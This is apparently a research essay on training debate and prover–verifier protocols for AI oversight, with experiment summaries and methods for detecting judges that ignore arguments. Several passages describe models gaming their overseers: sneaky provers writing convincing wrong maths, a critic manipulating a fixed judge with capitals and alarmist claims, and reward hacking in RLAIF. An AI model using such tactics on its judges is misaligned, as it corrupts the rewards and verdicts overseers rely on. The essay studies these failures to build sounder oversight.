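A verifier that commits first has no reason to ignore a prover with proofs, but ordinary gradient descent does not include commitment. Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff (2019), in *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games*, approximate it by having the leader learn slowly and the follower quickly. From the leader's point of view, the follower has then always settled on its best reply. The leader also needs a different gradient, which counts how that reply would change. For a verifier with parameters *v* and loss $f_v$, leading a prover with parameters *p* and loss $f_p$, it is

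$$\nabla_v f_v \;-\; \nabla_p f_v\,\big(\nabla_p^2 f_p\big)^{-1}\,\nabla_{pv} f_p .$$

The first term is the ordinary gradient. The second estimates how the prover's best reply would shift and how that would change the verifier's loss.

In zero-sum games, every stable resting point of this procedure is a Stackelberg equilibrium, at least compared with nearby strategies. Fiez and colleagues note that in other games the procedure can also settle at points that aren't Stackelberg equilibria. A prover–verifier game isn't zero-sum, because both players are rewarded when the verifier accepts a true claim.

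The method also has trouble where it would be most useful. If the verifier ignores the prover, the prover's loss is the same for every strategy, so the matrix $\nabla_p^2 f_p$ is zero and has no inverse. In the two-message model with proofs, suppose *r* = −0.2 and the prover has already settled on its best reply, sending no proofs. Raising *r* to −0.19 changes neither the prover's reply nor the verifier's accuracy. The verifier gains only once *r* is above zero, and a method that examines only small changes cannot detect that gain. The Stackelberg theorems avoid this problem because they let the verifier compare all its rules at once.

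A different learning rate does not by itself make a player the leader. Fiez and colleagues distinguish their procedure from ordinary gradient descent with different learning rates, which lacks the second term. On the binary erasure channel, the slow prover of Theorem 4 does not lead, because it ignores how the verifier will respond, and it ends up disclosing everything. The prover of Theorem 5 anticipates the verifier's response and ends up silent at any speed.

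In their simulations of the binary erasure channel, Anil and colleagues updated the verifier five times for every prover update, the reverse of a slow leader. They were looking for a Nash equilibrium, since the full gradient for a leader often takes too much computation. Every verifier-leading equilibrium in their game is also a Nash equilibrium, so they could find a Nash equilibrium first and then use the frozen-verifier tests to check whether it was verifier-leading.

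A fast verifier has a further advantage near babbling. In the two-message model with *p*₁ = 0.1, a verifier five times as fast as the prover can overcome its initial distrust if *r* starts no lower than −0.22. The limit is −0.1 at equal speeds and −0.045 if the verifier is five times slower, as a leader is supposed to be. Slowing the verifier down without giving it the leader's gradient therefore makes the prover more likely to abandon its proofs before the verifier has learnt to value them.

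A fast prover becomes useful later, when the verifier responds to messages but might still accept a clever fake. The image experiment roughly followed this order, starting with one update per round for each side. Whenever the verifier's accuracy stayed above 75% for 20 rounds, the prover got more updates, up to 15 per round. Anil and colleagues report that such an increase speeds up the move from nearly robust to fully robust protocols. They do not compare schedules quantitatively, so the best time to switch remains unknown.

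### Anticipating the other side's next step

For a large prover, calculating the inverse matrix in the leader's gradient takes too much computation. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (LOLA; Foerster et al., 2018) replaces the matrix with a single number, the opponent's learning rate η. The player then anticipates one learning step by its opponent rather than the opponent's final reply.

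In the two-message model, the effect depends on who does the anticipating.

- If the prover has only cheap talk, anticipation adds nothing to the verifier's gradient. The verifier expects *p*₁ and *p*₀ to move by equal amounts, and their effects on its accuracy cancel.
- If the prover has proofs, the verifier's gradient changes from *p*₁ to *p*₁ + η*r*. This strengthens whichever attitude the verifier already has, so it speeds up learning when *r* is positive but can deepen distrust when *r* is negative.
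- If the prover is the one that anticipates, its gradient changes from *r* to *r* − η(1 − *p*₁). When the verifier barely reacts, this is negative, and the prover withholds its proofs so as not to teach the verifier what silence means.

A developer who wants the verifier to lead should therefore give this ability to the verifier alone. Even then, LOLA's resting points need not be Nash or Stackelberg equilibria, as Fiez and colleagues point out. Hammond and Adam-Day add that LOLA may not converge at all, although a mixture of LOLA and a related method does converge to stable points if all players use it and start nearby.

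### Comparing graphs

Hammond and Adam-Day tested several protocols on a task where the verifier must decide whether two graphs (sets of points joined by lines) are *isomorphic*, meaning that relabelling the points of one would turn it into the other. They used 10,000 pairs with 7 to 11 points per graph, half of them isomorphic. The verifier's network was too shallow to tell all the pairs apart on its own, while the prover's was deeper. They trained both with reinforcement learning and repeated the training with ten random seeds.

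Only one of the four protocols improved on its baseline, in which the prover sent random messages.

| Protocol | Did the verifier's performance improve? |
|---|---|
| One prover sends a single message | No |
| Two provers debate | No |
| One prover answers the verifier's questions over several rounds | Yes |
| Two cooperating provers answer questions separately | No |

Hammond and Adam-Day attribute this mainly to the task, which the verifier can solve simply by asking questions. The verifier picks a random point in one graph and asks the prover for its counterpart in the other. If the prover can return a similar point, the graphs are probably isomorphic. A verifier that can't send messages can't use this method, and Hammond and Adam-Day think the method is harder to learn with more than one prover.

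The failures may therefore have different causes. With a single message, the prover could only name a pair of points it chose itself, which proves little, so perhaps no informative equilibrium was available. With two provers, the verifier could in principle have questioned one and ignored the other, so an informative strategy was available but training did not find it. This is closer to the coordination problem. The published measurements cover only accuracy and conversation length, so we can't tell from them whether the verifiers ignored the messages or reacted to them in an unhelpful way.

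Two further results suggest that training succeeded only under narrow conditions. The gain from interaction was largest for verifiers that could not solve the task alone but were capable enough to learn to use the prover's answers. Accuracy in the successful protocol also rose abruptly when the number of training pairs reached 10,000. With fewer pairs, all of the protocols might have appeared to fail.

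Hammond and Adam-Day discuss the slow-leader method and LOLA, but acknowledge that they left some of these more advanced techniques out of their training on graphs, so the experiment did not test commitment.

### Paying both sides to use the channel

If neither side will start communicating unless the other does, a developer can reward them for starting. Eccles and colleagues tried two such rewards on pairs of agents with the same goal.

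The first reward, for *positive signalling*, encourages the speaker to send different messages in different situations. It is highest when the speaker uses all its messages equally often overall but is fairly predictable in any one situation. The second, for *positive listening*, rewards the listener for behaving differently than it would if it received no messages. Each reward gives the other agent something to learn from before a useful code exists.

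In one task, the speaker and the listener each saw a handwritten digit, and the listener had to name the sum. The speaker could send one of 20 messages. In the other task, one agent could see a treasure but not reach it, and its partner could reach the treasure but had to search for it. Each entry below gives the share of 50 training runs in which the agents learned to communicate usefully.

| Extra reward | Adding digits | Finding treasure |
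|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 28% |
| Positive listening | 88% | 64% |
| Positive signalling | 98% | 84% |
| Both | 100% | 94% |

Without an extra reward, the agents adding digits scored 0.1, the same score a listener can achieve by ignoring the speaker. The order of events also fits the explanation, since the listener's potential gain from using the messages rose before the speaker's with the signalling reward and after it with the listening reward.

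A third reward, given to the speaker for influencing the listener, did not help, and all 50 runs on the digit task still failed. Eccles and colleagues explain that the messages that most influence a given listener may have nothing to do with what the speaker sees. The same objection would apply to rewarding a debater for how much it influences the judge.

Even with the two successful rewards, agents did not always learn a good code. In the treasure task, they often reported on only one of the four tunnels, leaving the partner to search the rest.

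Some common training methods instead push agents towards uninformative play. Developers often add a bonus for randomness so that agents keep exploring, and Eccles and colleagues warn that this favours messages close to random. In the two-message model with shared interests and balanced labels, giving both sides this bonus makes babbling stable only if its weight is more than half the value of a correct verdict. Hammond and Adam-Day used a weight of 0.001 in their graph experiment. A bonus that small is more likely to matter when the verifier already has a clear best guess, as in the 70% example, because it can then determine whether the messages ever become informative enough to use.

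The agents in all these experiments shared goals, so the results may not carry over to persuaders. A persuader with only cheap talk could earn the signalling reward by making its messages depend on an irrelevant feature, such as the length of the question. The verifier would then earn the listening reward for reacting to those messages, although they are useless. If the prover has proofs, a temporary signalling reward might help by making it send them more often at the start, while the verifier is still learning how informative they are. The listening reward is riskier because the verifier earns as much for distrusting a proof as for believing it, and a prover whose proofs are distrusted early on may stop sending them.

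## What have experiments with language models found, and how can babbling be detected?

The agents in those experiments had to invent a code. Language models begin with a shared language and some ability to assess an argument, so their training usually starts outside a babbling equilibrium. Experiments with them therefore show whether training preserves or improves the information in the messages, but reveal less about whether models could escape babbling through training.

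### Training debaters and a judge together

In 2023, Anthropic trained debaters and a judge at the same time, and described the results in its *Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*. The questions came from QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about long passages. The judge saw a question and two possible answers but not the passage. Two copies of a debater, which had the passage, each wrote one argument for an assigned answer without seeing the other's. Software checked whether each quotation in the arguments appeared in the passage, and the judge was told to trust only the verified ones.

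Each debater's reward was the judge's log-odds for its assigned answer, whether or not that answer was correct, so both debaters were persuaders. The judge learnt from the correct answers to the training questions. A second, blind judge learnt from the same answers but never saw the arguments. All the models started as versions of Claude 2. The table gives accuracy on 500 questions not used in training.

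| Training step | Judge that reads the arguments | Blind judge | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% | 5.9 points |
| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% | 8.7 points |
| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% | 10.7 points |

The gap between the two judges' accuracy is the natural test for babbling because the blind judge estimates how accurate the verdicts would be without the messages. That baseline was well above 50% here, since the wording of a question and its answers often hints at which answer is correct. If the first judge had only become better at guessing from the wording, the blind judge should have improved as well, but it memorised the training answers and did not improve on new questions.

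The judge's learning explains the improvement better than any change in the debaters. Each row averages over debaters from several stages of training, and only the judge differs between rows. When two debaters were equally strong, their strength had no clear effect on the judge's accuracy.

A judge that was free to ignore two debaters learnt to make more use of their arguments. But the conditions were favourable, because the debaters had verifiable messages, the judge had correct answers to learn from, and it already scored 5.9 points above the blind baseline before training. The experiment doesn't show whether a judge that started out ignoring the arguments would have learnt to use them.

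### Helpful and sneaky provers

Kirchner and colleagues trained provers and verifiers on school maths problems, using models from the GPT-4 family. Each round had two phases.

1. A small verifier learnt to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. Its examples came from the original prover and the provers of earlier rounds, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions.
2. The prover then trained against that verifier, which stayed fixed during this phase. A prompt gave it either the helpful or the sneaky role described earlier.

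Both models returned to their original weights at the start of every round, so only the verifier's examples changed. This makes it hard for babbling to persist, because any distrust the verifier learned in one round doesn't carry over to the next, and its examples can still include arguments that the current prover no longer uses.

Over the rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to find incorrect solutions that scored as well as correct ones. Because the helpful and sneaky provers shared their weights, the researchers also trained separate attackers. After the first round, none of these attackers succeeded within 8,000 steps against verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's computing power. Verifiers with a thousandth of the prover's computing power remained vulnerable to two of the three attacks until the fifth round.

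The helpful prover's solutions also became easier for people to judge. In the main study, 75 people had 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct, and they were faster and more accurate on solutions from later rounds. This is evidence against a private code between prover and verifier, because such a code would have been useless to people who hadn't learnt it.

A further experiment removed the roles and rewarded the prover only for the verifier's score. In each round, the prover's solutions eventually became mostly wrong while still convincing the verifier. This generally took longer in later rounds, so the verifier was learning from its past mistakes. But a small pilot study found no significant improvement in how well people judged these solutions, and the researchers warn that the pilot had design flaws.

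Kim and Lee trained their solver-and-translator version in a similar way, with Llama-2-7b models as solver and translators and the smaller Qwen2-1.5B as verifier. These are the answer accuracies on 1,024 test problems:

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver followed by faithful translator | 56.9% |
| Single prover trained in the style of Kirchner and colleagues | 22.3% |

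The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, which is why the second and third figures are almost equal. They would be just as close if the verifier had learnt nothing, because a translator can copy an answer without making it easier to check. The sneaky translator needed more steps to find convincing false arguments in the second round than in the first, which is better evidence of whether the verifier learnt anything. Kim and Lee did not test the translations on people.

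Their reward also differed from the one in their theorem. When the solver was wrong, the faithful translator lost reward for scoring far above the average of its own attempts. This penalty gave it some incentive to make doubtful answers look doubtful, which a reward for persuasion alone would not do.

### A verifier that drifts towards rejecting everything

Hammond and Adam-Day followed their graph experiments with a task in which the verifier had to decide whether a Python program met its specification. For each problem, they took two human-written solutions and had a language model insert a subtle bug into one. The typical bug changed only seven characters. GPT-4o was the prover, and the weaker GPT-4o-mini was the verifier.

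All the protocols did better than a verifier trained without a prover. The largest gains, around 11%, came from the two protocols in which the verifier asked questions over several rounds, one with a single prover and one with two. These also rejected fewer correct programs than the others.

In the debate protocol, the verifier rejected too many programs, and training made this worse. Hammond and Adam-Day used *expert iteration*, which fine-tunes models on their own past conversations, and kept only the conversations that ended in a correct verdict. Suppose that half the programs are correct and that a verifier unable to tell which ones accepts 30% of all programs at random. It will judge 30% of the correct programs and 70% of the faulty ones correctly, so only 30% of the kept conversations end in acceptance. The selection leaves the verifier's bias unchanged, and if fine-tuning exaggerates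 the more common answer, the verifier drifts towards rejecting everything.

A verifier that rejects everything is uninformative. But the verifier trained without a prover also drifted toward rejecting everything, so incentives between the players didn't cause the drift.

To correct the drift, the researchers replaced the verifier's guess with the true verdict in some of the conversations, and reduced the share of replacements as training went on. This method, which they called *stabilised* expert iteration, greatly reduced the drift. It also improved every protocol on the hardest cases, measured by how often the verifier was wrong in all ten attempts at the same program. The improvement was particularly large for debate.

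Stabilised training also made the verifier working alone much more accurate, but had only a small effect on the average accuracy of the protocols with provers. Much of the original 11% gain may therefore have come from comparing the protocols with a poorly trained baseline.

### Did prover–estimator debate collapse into babbling?

Guan and Hou (2026) report in *When Debate Fails* that prover–estimator debate did not work when they trained language models to play it. In this protocol, the prover breaks a claim into subclaims, the estimator gives each one a probability, and the prover chooses which to examine further. Their abstract describes agents that exploit the estimator's weaknesses or "collapse into non-informative equilibria". The measurements support the simpler description that the agents hardly learnt at all.

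Both debaters, the prover and the estimator, started from the same small model, Llama-3.2-1B, and trained for up to 100 iterations on questions from QuALITY. The estimator learnt at every iteration from a stronger model's true-or-false labels, and the prover learnt by reinforcement learning at every fifth iteration. The stronger model also judged the final subclaim, so the judge was fixed while the debaters trained together.

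The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover's behaviour, measured by its statistical distance from the original model, barely changed. Guan and Hou remark that a frozen prover would probably have produced similar results. Versions with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did no better.

If training has barely changed the prover, there is little evidence that the players reached any equilibrium. In a sample transcript, the subclaims had little to do with the original claim, and the estimator gave them all probabilities near 0.5. Babbling would look like this, but so would two models that were too weak for the task. The 60% accuracy is also uninformative by itself, because an estimator that called every subclaim true would match it if 60% of them were true.

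Guan and Hou conclude that there is a structural mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what gradient training can learn, and that the failure was not just a matter of scale. The coordination problem shows that such a mismatch is possible, but this experiment can't separate it from the other difficulties they list: small models, noisy labels, short debates and no direct training in how to break down a claim. They recommend training the estimator on a clean set of subclaims before letting the two sides adapt to each other. If the prover still failed to learn against a competent estimator, that would be stronger evidence of a problem with the incentives.

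### Training debaters against a fixed judge

The clearest evidence that training debaters can help comes from a study whose judge did not learn alongside them. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, also used QuALITY questions and hid the passage from the judge. They fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo on human verdicts from earlier debates, then kept this judge fixed while training a Llama3-8B model to win.

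As the debater improved, the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. The researchers also trained a model for consultancy, in which it argued without an opponent for an assigned answer that was wrong half the time. This model also became more persuasive, but the judge's accuracy did not improve.

The debater learnt to rely more on evidence from the passage, and the consultant learnt to rely on it less. After training, the debater quoted 96% more words from the passage and the consultant quoted 70% fewer, though the consultant's decrease was barely statistically significant. In the consultant's second speech, 98% of what it quoted had already appeared in its first.

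Rebuttal seems to have contributed little. The judge was 77% accurate on debates and 75% accurate when it read side by side the speeches of two consultants, one for each answer, who had not seen each other's arguments. Single-turn debates, which allowed no reply, were as useful as two-turn debates.

A later experiment shows how a fixed judge can stop being informative. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, by Brown-Cohen and Kenton, describes work at Google DeepMind on reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), where a language model's judgement serves as the reward. One model, Alice, solved competition maths problems. A second, Bob, criticised her solutions, and a judge decided whether Alice was right. The paper describes training only the debaters, with the judge as a fixed source of reward.

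When Alice trained without Bob, the judge's approval kept rising, but Alice's true accuracy peaked early and then fell. With Bob, her accuracy reached a higher peak and stayed there. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between Alice's best accuracy when trained with the judge alone and her best accuracy when trained using the correct answers.

This result depended on limiting what Bob could write. In early experiments without a limit, he learnt to manipulate the judge, and Alice's accuracy collapsed. Even with the limit, his critiques used bold type and capital letters and insisted that her solution contained a catastrophic flaw. The full paper, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), includes a sample of the debaters' instructions, which caps the visible response at 150 words.

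Bob can use capital letters whether or not Alice is right. If they are enough to win, the verdict no longer depends on her solution, and she learns nothing about maths from her reward. A judge that kept training on correct answers could learn to ignore the capital letters, but the method is meant for training models on tasks where nobody has those answers. A judge that is able to learn to ignore capital letters can also learn to ignore everything else.

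### When does a critic help an untrained judge?

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) trained neither the debaters nor the judge. A strong model proposed an answer to a programming or logic problem, the same model acting as a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. The judge could see the whole problem, so the critic had no hidden evidence to reveal.

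For comparison, the judge also evaluated the proposer's defence of its answer with no critic present. The researchers scored the judge with macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for recognising correct answers and for recognising incorrect ones. This metric penalises a judge that gives the same verdict every time. They also reviewed how often the judge did its own checks when its verdict was right.

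| Debater and judge | Gain from adding a critic | Judge checked, without critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B (code) | 14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash (logic) | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 (logic) | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B (code) | 1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B (code) | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

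The last two differences were not statistically significant. The first gain fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt for the judge.

In the three pairs where debate helped, the critic was better at recognising correct answers than a judge that saw only the problem and the proposed answer. In the other two pairs, the critic and judge were about equally good at this, so the critic had little to add. The judges in those two pairs also did fewer checks of their own when they had a critic's output to read. Five pairs are too few to show which of these differences mattered more, or whether both reflect how capable the models were.

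Most of the benefit came from the critic's first message, as in Arnesen and colleagues' single-turn debates. Adding rebuttals made no measurable difference. The critic helped mainly by stopping the judge from accepting wrong answers, an error that would be especially harmful if the verdict were used as a training reward.

None of these critics had been trained to win, and each was free to agree with the proposer, so a judge could benefit from trusting the critic's opinion. If training rewarded the critic for one particular verdict, its unsupported opinion would become cheap talk. A judge that had been checking the critic's points would then be better able to keep learning from it than a judge that had simply trusted its opinion.

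### Why high accuracy in training proves little

A judge can be accurate in training without using the arguments as intended. It may have memorised the answers, as Anthropic's blind judge did, or it may be able to solve the questions alone. In the maths experiments, for instance, a verifier could do the calculation itself and compare the result with the prover's final answer without reading the reasoning. The right baseline there would be a verifier that sees only the problem and the final answer.

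A judge may also recognise who wrote the argument. Suppose a helpful prover is right 95% of the time, a sneaky one is wrong 95% of the time, and each writes half the solutions. A verifier that can tell their styles apart will be 95% accurate without checking any maths. If the sneaky prover learns to imitate the helpful one's style, the verifier will accept its mistakes.

Kirchner and colleagues found evidence of this risk when they trained a very small model to guess whether the helpful or the sneaky prover had written a solution. By the end of the first round, the model ranked a random helpful solution above a random sneaky one almost every time. By the last round it did no better than chance, so the later verifiers can't have relied on cues simple enough for that model to detect.

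The reward affected how long the difference in style lasted. Under a second reward, which followed the theorem more closely, the two provers stayed easy to tell apart throughout training, and the sneaky prover did not consistently need more steps to fool the verifier in later rounds. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a verifier can't become more robust by training on examples that it can sort by style. The reward that worked better put more weight on being convincing, even if the provers stayed in role somewhat less.

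### What a blind baseline can miss

The most direct test of whether a judge gains from the messages is to compare it with a blind judge, which doesn't see them. Hammond and Adam-Day's experiment shows that a poorly trained blind judge can make the messages look more useful than they are. Both judges should have the same training questions, the same number of updates and the same chance to reason before answering. Otherwise, the gap between them may reflect an advantage in training or computation.

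Even a fair comparison with a judge that doesn't see the messages can't show why the messages help. A judge that recognises a superficial sign of whether the answer is correct will beat that baseline by as much as a judge that checks proofs, until the prover removes the sign.

A gap of zero is also ambiguous. Suppose debate raises accuracy from 60% to 80% on half the questions and lowers it from 80% to 60% on the rest. The average stays at 70%, so debate gives no overall gain, but the judge isn't ignoring the debaters. Examining the two groups separately would show that the judge needs better protection from misleading arguments, which is a different problem from babbling.

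Small gains in judge accuracy are hard to distinguish from none. If two judges are each about 70% accurate on separate sets of 500 questions, chance alone will often produce a difference of up to nearly 6 points. Using more questions or testing both judges on the same ones reduces this uncertainty.

### Changing the messages

Another test is to give the judge the wrong messages. An evaluator can shuffle the transcripts, so that the judge reads a debate about a different question, or swap the debaters' sides. If the verdicts stay the same, the judge is probably ignoring the transcripts.

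Shuffling transcripts between questions can lower a judge's accuracy even when the real debates were uninformative. Suppose a judge is 70% accurate with no transcript, 70% with the right one and 60% with a shuffled one. The real debates added nothing to the blind baseline, and accuracy fell to 60% because the shuffled ones confused the judge. Using transcripts from another debate on the same question is a fairer test, because they are at least relevant.

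Some answers are easier to defend than others, so when Arnesen and colleagues compared debaters, they ran each contest twice, swapping sides the second time. This helps to separate a debater's strength from the strength of its position. The same procedure can also reveal whether a judge favours whichever debater speaks first or has a particular name.

Shuffling the messages tests whether the judge reacts to them. An evaluator can also estimate how much usable information the messages contain, as described earlier, by training a new judge on the transcripts and comparing it with a blind judge. Together, the two tests separate situations that accuracy alone cannot distinguish.

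| | Verdicts change when the transcripts are shuffled | Verdicts do not change |
|---|---|---|
| A new judge gains from the transcripts | The messages are useful and the judge reacts to them, though perhaps badly | The messages are useful but the judge ignores them |
| A new judge gains nothing | The judge reacts to messages that tell it nothing | Consistent with babbling |

The new judge may fail to learn from messages that would help a more capable one, so the bottom row applies only to judges of similar ability.

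Even the bottom-right result doesn't prove that the players are in equilibrium. To check, the evaluator can write a valid argument of a kind the debaters never use and show it to the judge. If the judge responds to it, a debater could win more often by using such arguments, so the players aren't in a babbling equilibrium and the debaters have failed to find a better strategy. If the judge ignores even a valid proof, the coordination problem could explain why the debaters never provide one. Applying this test to Guan and Hou's estimator could help show whether the prover lacked an incentive to improve or just lacked the ability.

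### Attacking a frozen judge

An evaluator can also attack a frozen judge with a stronger or better-trained prover, as in the earlier experiments on small networks. This can reveal tells and private codes that the blind baseline counts as useful information.

On its own, the test favours babbling, because messages can't change the verdict of a judge that ignores them. The evaluator must therefore also measure how often the judge accepts true claims supported by good arguments.

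In two of their attacks, Kirchner and colleagues avoided part of this problem by counting an attack as successful when incorrect solutions scored as highly as the helpful prover's correct ones. A verifier that gave every solution the same score would fail this test once the attacker began writing incorrect solutions.

A failed attack shows only that one kind of attacker didn't find an exploit with a given amount of training, not that none exists. Kirchner and colleagues describe their own attacks as far from complete. The number of steps an attacker needs is useful for comparing verifiers but doesn't measure how safe any of them is.

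A related test replaces the judge instead of the prover. Arnesen and colleagues showed their speakers' arguments to GPT-4o, which had not had their judge's special training. The debaters' win rates with the two judges correlated at 0.98, compared with 0.51 for the consultants. So the debaters had learnt to persuade both judges, while some of what the consultants had learnt worked only on the judge they trained against. However, both judges came from the same developer and could share weaknesses that the comparison would not expose.

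### Does the judge check or trust?

A judge that trusts a reliable critic can be as accurate as one that checks every point, so accuracy doesn't distinguish them until the critic becomes less reliable. Elasky and colleagues looked for signs of trusting or checking in the judge's written reasoning, using a questionnaire that asked, among other things, whether the judge had worked anything out for itself.

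Written reasoning can give a false impression of checking. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a shorter account of the same experiments, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal describe a critic that correctly pointed out that a program failed when its input was zero. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, then wrote a table of checks in which the program had a special rule for zero. The program had no such rule, but the judge accepted the program with high confidence. A reviewer who only counted the checks would have recorded this as careful verification.

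In another of their examples, a judge accepted a faulty program after trying the sample inputs and one trivial case, none of which triggered the mistake. When a critic supplied an input on which the program failed, the same judge worked through it and changed its verdict.

Changing the critique would test the judge's behaviour more directly. An evaluator could take a correct objection, change one number to make the objection false, and show the judge each version. A judge that checks objections will accept the first and reject the second. One that trusts the critic will accept both, and one that ignores the critic will react to neither. The result would apply only to the kinds of error the evaluator planted, and a debater trained to win might find others that the judge doesn't check.
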